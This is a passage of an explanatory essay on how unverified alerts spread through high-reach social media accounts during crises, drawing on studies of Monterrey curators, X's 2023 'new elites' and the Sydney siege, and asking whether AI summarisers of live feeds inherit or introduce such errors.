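# Unverified alerts in crisis feeds: how high-reach accounts spread them, and whether AI summarisers repeat the failure

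## Rumours, alerts and the accounts that relay them

When a shooting, a war or a natural disaster begins, people want news before anyone has had time to check the facts. Many turn to social media, where witnesses post what they think they have seen and accounts with large audiences relay some of those posts. In a typical case, a woman in a shopping centre hears bangs and posts that someone may be shooting. An account with half a million followers, already covering a real attack across town, relays her post as news of a second gunman. Forty minutes later the police announce that nobody fired a shot in the shopping centre and that the noise came from collapsing shelves. Some of the people who read the warning never see the denial and go on believing there was a second gunman.

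AI systems now turn the same posts into answers, headlines and alerts. Whether they repeat the large account's failure depends on what that failure was. Researchers developed much of the vocabulary for describing it long before these systems existed.

A *rumour* is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it. An *unverified alert* is a rumour about a present danger that prompts people to act, such as by running, hiding or driving out of town. It appears in a *crisis feed*, the live stream of posts, messages or radio traffic about an emergency. A *curator* is an account that selects reports from others and relays them to a large audience. *The New War Correspondents* (2015) uses the word in a similar way, for people relaying reports of drug-war violence in Mexican cities. *Reach* is the number of people who see a message. It can be far smaller than the author's follower count, because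 followers are asleep or looking elsewhere, or far larger, because strangers see copies. A *correction* is any message that denies or amends an earlier claim, or adds missing context to it. Examples include the police announcement and a follow-up in which a curator adds that the report came from a single witness.

### A rumour can be true

Most people who study rumours define them by the weakness of the evidence, although in everyday speech the word suggests falsehood. The psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumours as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation", where "instrumentally relevant" means that people expect to find the statement useful. A true statement can therefore be a rumour if the only evidence for it is weak, such as a child's report of what classmates said. In the week after the bombing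 of Hiroshima, people exchanged explanations of what had happened. One was that the Allies had destroyed the city with a fine mist of gasoline. Another, that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles, was correct but unverified, so it was also a rumour.

Official sources can also be unreliable. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported rape, killings and anarchy in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief, whose statements later turned out to be unsubstantiated. DiFonzo and Bordia count these reports as rumours, although people passed them on as fact.

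Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, collected Twitter conversations about nine news events of 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris and the siege of a Sydney café. Journalists on the team followed the events as they happened and judged the claims afterwards. Of 330 rumour conversations, 159 were about claims that proved true, 68 were about claims that proved false, and 103 were about claims that remained unverified. The sample leans towards widely shared posts, and the 330 conversations cover only 140 separate stories, so the figures describe what people were reading better than the reliability of witnesses in general. Even so, a curator who refused to relay any of these rumours would have held back more than twice as many true reports as false ones.

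Waiting would have helped, but false rumours took longer to resolve, with a median of more than 14 hours against about two for true ones. (The team found the post that settled the matter in only 129 of the 227 cases with a known answer.) A false alarm can therefore stay in the feed unrefuted for much of a day. Replies are a poor guide in the meantime, as Zubiaga and colleagues found that users tended to support every rumour while it was still unverified. Readers need *independent corroboration*, meaning agreement between reports that do not derive from the same original source, so ten posts that copy the woman in the shopping centre count as one report.

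Some computer science research conflates unverified information with false information. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (Sattarov and Choi, 2025), a survey of automatic methods, defines a rumour as widely circulating information that is unverified or of uncertain origin. It then defines rumour detection as a function that assigns each item a 0, for a rumour, or a 1, for true information. This scheme has no separate label for a rumour that is true, and a detector built on it can only produce a guess during the hours when nobody knows whether an item is true.

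### The study of information in a crisis

*Crisis informatics*, the field that studies these matters, deals with how people, organisations, information and technology interact before, during and after an emergency. Chris Hagar's *Crisis informatics* (2012) dates the term to her own 2006 paper. In 2007 Leysia Palen and Sophia Liu foresaw that communication technology would lead people to improvise during crises, though *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025) notes that their paper never explicitly mentions social media. Some researchers write "disaster informatics" instead, and *Disaster Informatics after the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025) treats the two names as largely interchangeable.

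The field differs from earlier work mainly in whom it counts as taking part in emergency response. Policy and technology had tended to concentrate on official responders such as police, fire services and relief agencies. Palen, in *Crisis Informatics*, adds members of the public and describes emergency response as a system in which information moves within and between official and public channels. On that view, a curator with no training or official post is part of the emergency response, whether or not the emergency services approve.

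### Why people pass rumours on

Systematic research on rumour in North America grew out of the Second World War, when governments feared for morale at home. Its best-known product is a formula that the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman published in 1947:

R ~ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because i and a are multiplied, there should be no rumour if either is zero, that is, if people do not care about the subject or the question has a plain answer. Both are high in the first hour of an attack on one's own city. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, grants that these are the important variables but adds that nobody had demonstrated the precise relationship.

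Allport and Postman also ran experiments in which one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. The accounts grew shorter (they called this levelling), a few details came to dominate (sharpening), and the content shifted towards what the speakers already expected (assimilation). On this view, a rumour is a message that loses detail and accuracy as people repeat it.

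In *Improvised News* (1966), Shibutani instead treats rumour as a substitute for journalism. When people in a crisis want more news than the authorities and the press supply, they pool the information they have, argue over it and settle on the most plausible account. Anything that slows official news, such as censorship or a fallen telephone line, therefore leads to rumour.

If rumours go wrong through careless copying, a more faithful copyist, possibly a machine, would solve most of the problem. If they are a kind of group reasoning, it matters more who is heard and whether the group corrects its mistakes. Evidence from outside the laboratory partly favours Shibutani's view. His article cites a study by Theodore Caplow of American soldiers in the South Pacific, where many reports became more accurate as they spread. The men checked what they heard, dropped details that officials denied,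 and stopped listening to comrades who had been wrong before. Researchers who planted a rumour in a girls' school likewise found no distortion. But Shibutani concluded from comparing many cases that people relax their critical judgement when excitement is intense, and act on reports they would otherwise question. The soldiers had time and knew one another's records, whereas a stranger reading a crisis feed in its first half-hour may have neither advantage.

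After the floods of August 1955, a false report about a dam began to spread late one evening in Port Jervis, a small city in New York State below the dam, and about a quarter of the residents fled. Most people turned first to friends and relatives, but Shibutani notes that some took it upon themselves to broadcast the warning to anyone in range. A fire truck drove through the streets repeating it over a loudspeaker. Leaving was not foolish, because anyone who waited for confirmation would have been in danger if the report had been true. As DiFonzo and Bordia observe of the same rumour, a warning that a dam is about to burst gives people the chance to get out, which is a large part of why such rumours spread.

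Allport and Postman, like Shibutani, mostly thought of ambiguity as a shortage of news. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a history of the field, recounts two challenges to this view from the 1970s. Ralph Rosnow and Gary Alan Fine argued that plentiful news can also create ambiguity, since a free press carries accounts that contradict one another. Terry Ann Knopf, who examined rumours around the American urban riots of 1967 to 1969, held that people already in conflict create much of the ambiguity themselves when they interpret events. Both points fit a modern crisis feed, where reports are plentiful but few have been checked.

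The most useful modern restatement is *Rumors Have Rules*, an essay by Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird (2023) in Issues in Science and Technology. Their group at the University of Washington had studied online rumours since the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In 2016 it adopted the newer terms misinformation (false content, whatever the intent) and disinformation (false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose), but by 2022 it had returned to "rumour". The newer terms require an analyst to know that a claim is false, or what its author intended, and during an event the analyst usually knows neither. Calling a claim a rumour does not declare it true or false. Starbird's *Returning to Rumoring* explains that the terms still overlap, since a false rumour is misinformation and a disinformation campaign may plant a rumour or amplify an existing one.

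Spiro and Starbird list ten factors that help a rumour spread. Uncertainty and low trust in official sources are features of the situation. Six more are features of the rumour itself: its significance, familiarity, novelty and emotional force, the vividness of its evidence, and the opportunity it gives people to take part. They illustrate this last factor with a 1954 scare in which residents around Seattle began finding pits in their car windscreens and some blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Anyone with a car could take part by checking a windscreen they rarely looked at closely and reporting any pits.

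The last two items, deliberate manipulation and position, concern the network through which the rumour moves. Position matters because a rumour spreads further once it reaches what Spiro and Starbird call "high-audience nodes", a category that includes curators. Zubiaga and colleagues recall an extreme case from 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and caused alarm in American stock markets by posting that a bombing at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The list is more useful for thinking about a rumour than for forecasting its spread, because Spiro and Starbird apply it to episodes whose outcome they already knew and report no test of its predictions.

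### AI systems that read the feed

A *live-feed summariser* is an AI system that reads a live stream and produces a summary, headline, alert or answer from it. Four types are relevant here.

- Assistants that answer from live search. Someone asks whether the airport is open, and the system looks up recent pages and posts and writes a reply.
- Chatbots inside a social platform, such as Grok on X. Users can call on them in the middle of an argument about a post, and other people can read the answer.
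- Automatic headlines, which condense news stories or a run of posts into a line or two that the reader may never look behind.
- Apps that send *push alerts*, meaning notifications that reach users who have not asked a question. Some work from police and fire radio.

These systems can make three kinds of error that are easy to confuse from the outside. Suppose a chemical plant catches fire. If a resident wrongly posts that a toxic cloud is drifting towards the primary school and an assistant repeats this to a parent, the assistant has made an *inherited error*, because the false statement was already in the feed. If every post about casualties accurately reports two workers in hospital but an automatic headline reads "Two dead in plant fire", that is an *introduced error*, because the system created a false statement that was not in the feed. A *false rejection* is an output that calls a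 true report false or denies that a real event happened. An example would be a chatbot telling people that a witness's video of a second tank exploding is old and that there was no second explosion, when the tank did explode.

Lost doubt can involve both of the first two errors. Suppose a post reads "hearing there might be a gas leak, can anyone confirm?" and the summary reads "Gas leak at plant". If there is no leak, the claim is an error inherited from the feed, and the certainty is an error introduced by the system.

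A parent reading the answer on a phone cannot tell whether an error has occurred, or which kind, but someone with access to the feed can. The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. More careful rewriting reduces introduced errors but passes a false rumour along intact. More scepticism towards unconfirmed posts reduces inherited errors but raises the risk of false rejections, which may be the worst outcome in a real emergency. That risk is serious because most of the rumour conversations that Zubiaga and colleagues could settle concerned something true.

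The large account in the shopping-centre case picked one frightened person's post out of thousands and reported a possible shooting as a definite second gunman. Its reach spread the claim to people who would never have seen the original, and the correction came late, when part of the audience had moved on. An AI system need not share all of these faults. It also selects posts, but by search and ranking instead of a person's judgement, and it may keep a witness's hedges or remove them. It can revise its next answer within seconds of a denial, but someone who asked ten minutes earlier may never ask again and so miss the correction.

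Reach is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI assistants. An assistant has no followers, and most of its answers go to one person at a time. But when millions of people ask one model the same question, they may all get the same or nearly the same answer (*uniform output*). A false report could then reach as many people as a curator's post without anyone sharing it, and a sceptical neighbour would have no public post to reply to.

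## How a few accounts become the main source in a crisis

A curator has to build an audience, whereas an AI assistant gets one from the company that runs it. A crisis is a good time to build one because many people suddenly want news that the usual sources are not giving them. One of the most detailed studies of how this happens is about Mexico during the drug war.

### Silence and demand

Between 2006 and 2011, fighting among cartels, soldiers and police in Mexico killed more than 60,000 people, often in the middle of cities. Residents wanted to know which avenue to avoid on the way home, and neither the press nor the government reliably told them. Cartels contacted newsrooms daily to dictate what could appear. A newspaper in Saltillo admitted in an editorial that threats to its staff sometimes forced it to leave information out, and gangs burned down a newspaper office in Veracruz. Foreign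 reporters also described a mayor who disappeared for days and refused to discuss the violence. When the press or the government did report a gun battle, the report often came hours later or the next day. *Narcotweets* (Monroy-Hernández, Kiciman and colleagues, 2015) calls the result an "information vacuum".

Twitter users filled it by posting the time and place of shootings under hashtags, with one or more for each city. *The New War Correspondents*, by the same team at Microsoft Research, covers all 609,744 public tweets that carried the main hashtag for Monterrey, Reynosa, Saltillo or Veracruz over the 16 months from August 2010 to November 2011. In Monterrey, the most common words were place names, followed by words for shootings. Activity rose and fell with the violence, and the city's busiest day, with 7,027 tweets, was the day a casino attack killed 53 people.

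Participation was broad but very uneven. Assuming one resident per account, the team estimated that about 1.5% of the people in the four cities had posted at least once. About half of Monterrey's users (14,898) posted a single tweet, while nine posted more than a thousand each. Ten accounts each contributed at least 1% of the city's tweets, and together they contributed roughly 14%. Some of these ten had few readers, so the team picked out the four that were above the group's median in both followers (9,305) and mentions by other users (303). These four, which the team called curators, all took in reports, replied to people and retweeted dozens of posts from other accounts.

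Together the four curators had 115,678 followers, against 40,822 for the governor and 139,919 for the most popular news organisation in the city. The total overstates their audience because it counts people once for each curator they followed. On average, each curator had fewer followers than the governor. They stood out because they combined a sizeable audience with constant attention to the subject. CNN's Spanish-language account had more than a million followers but used the Monterrey hashtag only once in the whole period.

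The interviews and counts suggest how an ordinary account becomes a main source. Someone posts often under the hashtag, so people who search for it during a shooting find her posts. They retweet her to their friends, some of whom follow her. Witnesses now have a reason to send her what they see, since a warning from an account with eighty followers reaches almost nobody. With more reports, she is first with the news more often, which brings more followers. One curator, whom the researchers call Angela, gained many followers after a relative sent her the first photograph of people hanging from a bridge. The researchers note that being first is partly luck. They did not track how any account grew, so how much each step contributes is unknown.

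### What the curators said about their work

The team approached about a dozen of Monterrey's most active users, and four replied. Most preferred not to talk outside Twitter, so the interviews began in 140-character messages. The researchers later moved some to email and held one by voice call. The curators refused to identify themselves and often declined to answer questions, which was reasonable in a city where cartels had killed people for lesser offences. But the sample is very small, and anyone running an account for a cartel would have had the strongest reason not to reply.

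Those who answered felt the government and the media had abandoned them. Angela, who was in her early twenties and spent about 15 hours a day tweeting, called it a community service and compared herself to a war correspondent. Another curator, "Claudia", said people told her she was like an angel watching over them, and that this was one of her strongest reasons to continue.

They also competed for attention. Claudia disliked people passing on her tweets without crediting her. Angela complained that rivals copied her posts and changed the time she had typed into them, to look as if they had the news first. Readers can also mistake a copy with a changed time for a report from a second witness.

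Curators might have caught some errors by comparing reports, but they did not trust one another enough. One said she could not vouch for anybody because she did not know who was behind the other accounts. She was referring to a scandal in which a blog, citing military intelligence, alleged that a leading curator was tricking citizens into reporting the position of army convoys. News agencies could not confirm that cartels were using social media in this way. Angela thought even the most respectable of the four, a civic organisation called CIC, was hiding political interests. CIC had staff and offices, and it plotted reports received by phone, email and Facebook on a public map.

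Claudia got most of her reports from followers and some from television and newspapers. Angela relied more on phone calls from acquaintances and friends of friends. Curators often struggled to explain how they decided what to believe. When the researchers asked Claudia how she recognised a trustworthy tweet, she said "you use your instincts".

The curators' instincts may have had some basis, because a person who reads reports from one city all day, for months, can learn which senders are reliable, much as Caplow's soldiers learned which comrades to ignore. But the researchers did not compare the curators' posts with what had actually happened, so it is not known how often the curators were right. Elsewhere, a curator in Veracruz with more than 5,000 followers helped to spread a false report of a kidnapping at a school. The researchers proposed a tool that would show whether the people reporting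 an event were connected to one another, so that readers could give more weight to matching reports from unconnected people.

### Seven accounts in the first days of a war

The Monterrey curators covered one city for years, but in October 2023 a few accounts came to dominate English-language posts about the Israel-Hamas war within days of its start. On 20 October the Center for an Informed Public, Starbird's research centre at the University of Washington, published a rapid report on these accounts, which it called the "new elites" of X.

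According to Calcalist's *X factor*, the researchers chose the accounts by searching for posts from 7 to 10 October that contained words such as "Israel", "Hamas" or "Gaza" and had more than 500 likes. They added up the views for each account and listed the ten with the highest totals. They removed the accounts of Elon Musk, who owns X, and the US president because neither mainly posts news, and a third account because it does not post in English. The remaining seven were Visegrád 24, Mario Nawfal, OSINTdefender, The Spectator Index, War Monitor, Collin Rugg and Censored Men. None belonged to a traditional news organisation.

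The researchers compared them with six accounts run by CNN, the BBC, the New York Times and Reuters. The follower totals below come from Khan's November 2023 article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

| | Seven "new elites" | Six news accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts counted | 1,834 | 298 |
| Total views | 1.6 billion | 112 million |
| Average views per post | 872,000 | 376,000 |
| Followers, mid-October | 6.74 million | 298.1 million |

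The seven accounts had about fourteen times as many views as the news accounts. Most of that gap came from volume, because the seven had six times as many qualifying posts, each with a little over twice the views. Someone who scrolled past forty of these posts could also be counted forty times. The comparison favours the seven as well, because the researchers picked them for their views and the news accounts for their followers. Even so, no news organisation made the top ten under a rule that applied to every account.

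Over the three days, the seven accounts got about 240 views per follower, while the news accounts got about 0.4. In Monterrey, a curator had gathered readers one at a time through searches and retweets, but reach on X in 2023 depended far more on which posts the platform showed people.

Gizmodo's *Meet the ‘New Elites’ Who Control Twitter’s Israel-Hamas News* quotes the report's lead author, Mike Caulfield, as saying that the main issue was not misinformation but what the news environment looked like. The findings therefore cover style and reach, and include no error rate. Most of the accounts opened posts with words like "BREAKING" or "JUST IN", sometimes with a siren emoji. They used many images of violence and rarely cited a source. Nawfal and War Monitor usually named the outlet but did not link to it.

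Two people behind the accounts answered Gizmodo's questions. Stefan Tompson, who founded Visegrád 24 with his brother and now runs it with about twelve people, agreed that posting unverified news quickly was risky, but argued that people who move too fast will always fill the space and that some would be far worse than he was. Nawfal said his team worked from a list of media sources, posting reports from some immediately and checking reports from others first. This is more of a procedure than Claudia's reliance on instinct, but it leaves most of the checking to the outlets on the list.

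### What X began to reward

Twitter used to give its blue check to public figures and organisations. After Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could buy one. Musk said that X would also promote paying users' posts in the "For You" timeline, where people see accounts they do not follow. X then began to share advertising revenue with these users based on how much engagement their posts attracted. Angela gained followers by being first, and a curator on X could also earn money from it, but neither reward depends on whether the report is true.

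X also gave less exposure to posts with links to other sites, so a curator who linked to the original report risked losing readers. Nawfal said this was why he left links out, though he told Gizmodo that he planned to try putting them in the replies. Leaving out links also makes copied reports harder to spot.

Musk promoted several of the seven accounts. He had replied to all but one of them since buying the company, which put their posts in front of his roughly 160 million followers. During the war he recommended OSINTdefender and War Monitor, then later deleted the recommendation. Gizmodo notes that in May both had reported an explosion near the White House that never happened. In the centre's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Meet ‘New Elites’ Who Control Twitter’s Israel-Hamas News*, the researchers say only that Musk's promotion "may explain some" of the accounts' dominance. They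 could not measure how much, and Caulfield told Gizmodo that X's restrictions on data made it hard to compare the platform before and after Musk bought it.

NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, examined the 250 most popular posts carrying false or unsubstantiated claims in the war's first week. Its much-cited finding was that 186 of them, or 74%, came from accounts with a blue check. Brookings' *The online information ecosystem during the Israel-Gaza crisis* uses this as evidence that the new policies rewarded careless posting. That may well be right, but the figure alone does not establish it. X was giving verified accounts extra exposure, so they probably wrote a large share of the popular accurate posts too, and the NewsGuard figure comes without a matching percentage for those posts.

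The badge also stopped being reliable proof of identity. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, verified accounts named "Mossad" and "Iran Military" had no connection with either organisation, according to EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*. Some such accounts said so in their profiles, but others were harder to recognise. Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found a blue-check account impersonating Sahar Emami, an Iranian newsreader who had been on air when a bomb hit her building. The account, which offered "real ground realities", grew to more than 190,000 followers.

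Even before most of these changes, accounts seem to have faced few consequences for being wrong. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) followed up posts containing misinformation from the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More than a year after they were posted, 84% were still online, and the platform had suspended only 26 of the 428 accounts responsible. Some of the 428 may have made honest mistakes, and few people would want all of those suspended. But a curator deciding whether to wait for confirmation had little to fear from the platform if the report turned out false.

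### Who people amplify in recent fires and wars

The accounts that dominate a crisis do not always supply news about the danger. In *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires*, Chen, Hagen and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 1.3 million posts from 2016 to 2025 and compared the large fires of 2020 with those in Los Angeles in January 2025. Only about one post in a hundred got more than 23 reposts in the 2020 fires, or more than 12 in the 2025 fires.

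The most reposted message in 2020, with 10,964 reposts, was a first-person eyewitness account. A post from Governor Gavin Newsom came next, followed by emergency-information accounts and established media. In 2025 the two most reposted messages came from the politician Bill Essayli, with 13,739 and 12,100 reposts. Local news accounts and accounts resembling police and fire scanners received about 4,000 to 5,000 reposts. Among the most amplified 1% of accounts, journalists drew about 90% of the engagement with negative reposts in 2020, while politicians drew about 57% in 2025.

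The two sets of fires were five years apart, and the Los Angeles fires became a national political dispute in a way the 2020 fires did not. Chen and colleagues also measured attitudes to government, not whether the posts were accurate. Still, their results suggest that someone following the most popular posts in January 2025 would have read more about whom to blame than about where the fire was.

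The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Extreme Weather* (2025) gives a starker example from the same fires. Misleading posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, which included claims that the fires were part of a globalist plot, drew 408 million views on X. That was more than all the relevant posts from ten leading news outlets and ten emergency organisations combined. The centre campaigns against the platforms it studies and searched for misleading posts among known climate deniers, so its work does not show how common such accounts are. The comparison does not depend on that sample being typical, however, because it uses only Jones's posts from it.

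Established media still do well in some crises. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) found that the top 1% of users, 81 accounts, received 61.5% of all engagement. Fifty-seven of them were not media outlets, and these included journalists, activists, commentators and a few parody accounts. But news outlets made up almost a third of the 81, compared with about a tenth of all users in the data. Most of the 81 already had large followings, which is closer to the pattern in Monterrey than to the October 2023 figures.

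A group of accounts can now quickly make itself look like a news service, as happened in the Iran war of 2026. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) traced two coordinated networks of about twenty accounts each. Many of the accounts posed as news sources, under names such as "News Now" and "China News", and most had bought blue checks since February. In one network, 80% of the accounts had changed their usernames since the war began. Together the networks drew more than a billion views in the war's first month, partly with AI-generated videos of attacks that had not taken place. The larger network received 772 million of those views, with slightly under a million followers in total. ISD's analysts repeatedly saw the posts in their own "For You" feeds, and accounts with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to the two networks' posts over 3,000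 times.

Unlike Angela, at least some of the people running these accounts must have known that the videos were fake. The people who passed the videos on may not have known. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes how high-profile accounts in the same war reshared a clip that supposedly showed damage from a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh. The clip showed an earlier car accident. A curator who shares such a clip in good faith gives it the same reach as one who is lying.

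Audience size is a poor guide to which accounts are unreliable. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, found 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts in 4.5 million posts about the 2023 war. The widely amplified misleading claims were concentrated in three of the groups, while the others mostly promoted causes, religious solidarity or humanitarian aid. Elmas and colleagues conclude that a platform could reduce misleading content much more by acting against the accounts that post most of it than by acting against the busiest amplifiers in general.

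### The case for curators

In Monterrey, official news often came too late or not at all, so someone who ignored curators and waited for the authorities could have ended up in a gunfight. Four accounts did part of the job that a public information officer does in the United States, three of them without the backing of an institution.

Curators also took serious risks. In Nuevo Laredo, near Reynosa, someone left two tortured bodies with a sign threatening the same for all "internet busybodies". The state of Veracruz charged two people with terrorism over the school rumour. These dangers help to explain why curators stayed anonymous, which made them hard to trust. A curator who published her name and sources might have been more credible, but she would also have endangered herself and the people who phoned her.

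The argument is weaker for the seven accounts of October 2023. Demand for news far exceeded supply then too, and Brookings notes that few journalists were on the ground in Gaza. But Nawfal told Gizmodo that most of his tweets came straight from established news outlets. His readers got the news faster and in a format that suited X, but most of them could have found the same reports elsewhere. Residents of Monterrey who stopped reading Angela would often have had to wait for the next day's newspaper, whose editors might have been too afraid to print the story.

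## How much one large account adds to the spread of a rumour

View counts like Nawfal's overstate how much a large account adds to a rumour's spread, because some of its readers would have come across the rumour anyway. The account's contribution is the number of people who saw the rumour minus the number who would have seen it if the account had not posted, and nobody can observe the second number. Researchers have instead studied how posts usually spread, which accounts write the posts that spread furthest and, in a few crises, where most copies of a rumour came from.

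### Broadcasts and chains

A post can reach ten thousand people in two quite different ways. In a *broadcast*, one account has a large audience and most readers get the post directly from it. In a *chain*, a few people see the post, one or two of them repost it to their own followers, some of those followers repost it in turn, and the audience builds up over many small steps. A simple model covers both:

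total views = first views / (1 − R)

First views are the ones a post gets from its author's own audience. R is the average number of new views that each view produces through reposts, and the model assumes that R is below 1. If R is 0.2, 100 first views lead to 20 more, those 20 lead to 4 more, and so on, until the total settles at 125. Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) gives the formula for advertisements that viewers can forward to their friends. In a longer version with the same title, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) advise big companies to start with the large audience that ordinary advertising provides and treat anything forwarded as a bonus.

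This example uses invented numbers. Suppose one follower in ten sees a post, one viewer in a hundred reposts it, and every reposter has 200 followers. Each repost then brings 20 new views and, on average, 0.2 new reposts, so R is 0.2. The third column shows a correction that people repost half as often as the rumour.

| Invented example | Witness | Curator | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 200 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
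| First views | 20 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total views | 25 | 12,500 | about 4,400 |

Reposts add a quarter to both the witness's and the curator's views, so the curator keeps the 500-fold advantage she started with. To catch up through reposts alone, the witness's post would need an R of 0.9984, meaning that almost every view led to another. The correction gets little more than a third of the curator's views, mostly because its author has a smaller audience. Even if people reposted it as readily as the rumour, it would get only 5,000 views.

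The total audience rises steeply as R, the size of each round of reposts relative to the one before, approaches 1. Reposts double the original audience when R is 0.5 and multiply it by ten when R is 0.9. When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer works, because the rounds don't shrink and the rumour keeps spreading until there are no new people to reach.

The model leaves out several things that matter in a crisis. It ignores how quickly a rumour spreads, although Starbird (2014), writing about the Boston Marathon bombing, cites an earlier finding that half of all retweets came within an hour of the original post. It counts someone who sees the rumour three times as three views. It also keeps R constant, whereas Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, argues that users influence one another less as a message gets further from its source.

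The least realistic assumption is that every reposter has 200 followers. If a curator reposts the witness's warning, the post gains 10,000 views at once, all of which would be attributed to the witness if views were counted per post.

### How much depends on the largest broadcast

In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced how Twitter users spread links to popular news, video, picture and petition sites between July 2011 and June 2012. Each time somebody introduced a link, they built a tree, or *cascade*, showing who had apparently got it from whom. The roughly one billion cascades contained 1.3 posts on average, so ten people who introduced a link led to about three reposts. In the simple model, that implies an R of about 0.23, close to the invented figure. About 99% of all posts came from the people who introduced the links or from their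 immediate followers.

Popular posts are too rare to show up clearly in an average like this, so the team looked separately at the one cascade in 4,000 that reached at least 100 accounts. They calculated each cascade's *structural virality*, which is the average number of steps between any two accounts in the tree. For 100 accounts, the figure is just under 2 if 99 of them reposted the author directly, and about 34 if they formed a single chain. Among pictures and videos, the median stayed below 3 even for cascades of 10,000 posts or more. News spread somewhat more through chains, with a median of about 3 for cascades of 100 and nearly 8 for the largest, which had about 3,000.

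Goel and colleagues conclude that if popularity depends consistently on any one feature, it is the size of the largest broadcast. That broadcast need not come first. A witness's post that passes through two small accounts before reaching a curator still gets most of its popularity from the curator's broadcast.

Posts about the Ebola outbreak spread even more through broadcasts. Liang, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *How did Ebola information spread on twitter*, analysed all 192,209 public tweets that mentioned the disease between March 2014 and May 2015 and had more than ten retweets. They found that 91% of the 12.4 million retweets came directly from the original post. Users whose posts attracted few retweets depended more on chains of retweets, and reached people beyond their followers through more influential accounts.

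Both teams had to infer where each user got a post, because Twitter credited every retweet to the original author. They generally assumed that the source was the account that had shared the post most recently, among those the user followed. Goel and colleagues estimated that they identified the right source about 95% of the time. But *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that larger cascades have more potential for error, so the figures are least certain for the most popular posts.

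### Two crisis rumours

In *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians*, Andrews, Fichet and colleagues (2016) examined two false rumours that started during fast-moving events. They collected tweets about each rumour, separated those that affirmed it from those that denied it, and interviewed an employee of the airline at the centre of the second rumour.

The first rumour came from the Sydney café siege of December 2014. A radio host reported that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb, when officers were on a planned tour of the local mosque. According to the University of Washington's account of the study, there were 1,279 tweets about the rumour; 38% affirmed it and 57% denied it. Nearly all the affirming tweets appeared in the first 80 minutes, and most of them stemmed from five accounts.

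In January 2015, flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijacking code from a WestJet plane flying from Vancouver to Mexico. The signal was probably an instrument error. More than 27,000 tweets followed, and again most of those affirming the rumour and most of those denying it were retweets of a small number of accounts.

Many of the accounts that drove these rumours were what Andrews and colleagues call "breaking news" accounts, which look official but do not necessarily confirm what they post. They closely resemble the curators of October 2023. Established media also helped spread the rumours, according to DataEthics' summary of the study, *How legacy media help spread rumors*.

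*How Information Snowballs* (Arif, Shanahan and colleagues, 2016), from the same university group, gives the follower counts behind some of the Sydney posts. The researchers collected 5.4 million tweets about the siege and had three people label each distinct tweet about a rumour as affirming, denying or neutral. For selected posts, they then counted the later tweets that were direct or very close copies.

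| Account | Subject of the post | Followers | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITV News | Possible explosives in the gunman's backpack | 522,238 | 90 |
| Sky News Australia | Police raids in Lakemba | 146,022 | 137 |
| An unnamed user | The police denial, passed on | 105,106 | 6 |
| Sputnik | Hostage-takers with "suicide belts" | over 59,000 | 2 |
| NewsOnTheMin | Gunman's backpack and vest, "likely a bomb" | 4,101 | 39 |
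| Australian Federal Police | Denial of the raids | 2,569 | 480 |

If both papers counted the same tweets, Sky News Australia's post and its copies made up a little over a quarter of all tweets affirming the Lakemba rumour, a large share for one account. But the table also shows that follower count can be a poor predictor of how often a post is copied. The police had the fewest followers of any account listed, yet their denial got the most copies. A user with forty times as many followers passed on the same denial and got six.

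Arif and colleagues call a post like ITV's a "giant", one like the police denial a "snowball" and one like Sputnik's a "fizzle". They chose these posts as illustrations, so the table does not show how common each type is. A fizzle may also have an effect that a count of copies misses. Someone who reads a denial may decide not to repeat the rumour, and Sputnik's followers could read its false report without reposting it.

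The police denial spread much further than the simple model predicts for an account of its size. The accounts that copied it had about 1.9 million followers in total, or nearly 4,000 each on average. The total counts shared followers more than once, and many followers would not have seen the post. Arif and colleagues interpret snowballs as a sign that people in a crisis find posts through searches and outside articles as well as through the accounts they follow. The police are also an obvious place to look for news about police raids, so a small official account may gain a large audience within minutes.

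Official denials seem to have helped in both cases. Tweets about the Lakemba rumour rose from three a minute to 62 just after the police posted, and 90% of the surge consisted of retweets of the police. The rumour never made a significant return. After WestJet posted two denials, talk of a hijacking fell quickly. But the balance of tweets in the Sydney case had begun to shift towards denial at about 12:35, a quarter of an hour before the police tweet, and at least one user had called the reports untrue at 12:01. The police may therefore have ended a rumour that was already losing support. Because the denials succeeded in both cases, they cannot show how often denials work.

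### Did large accounts make false news spread further?

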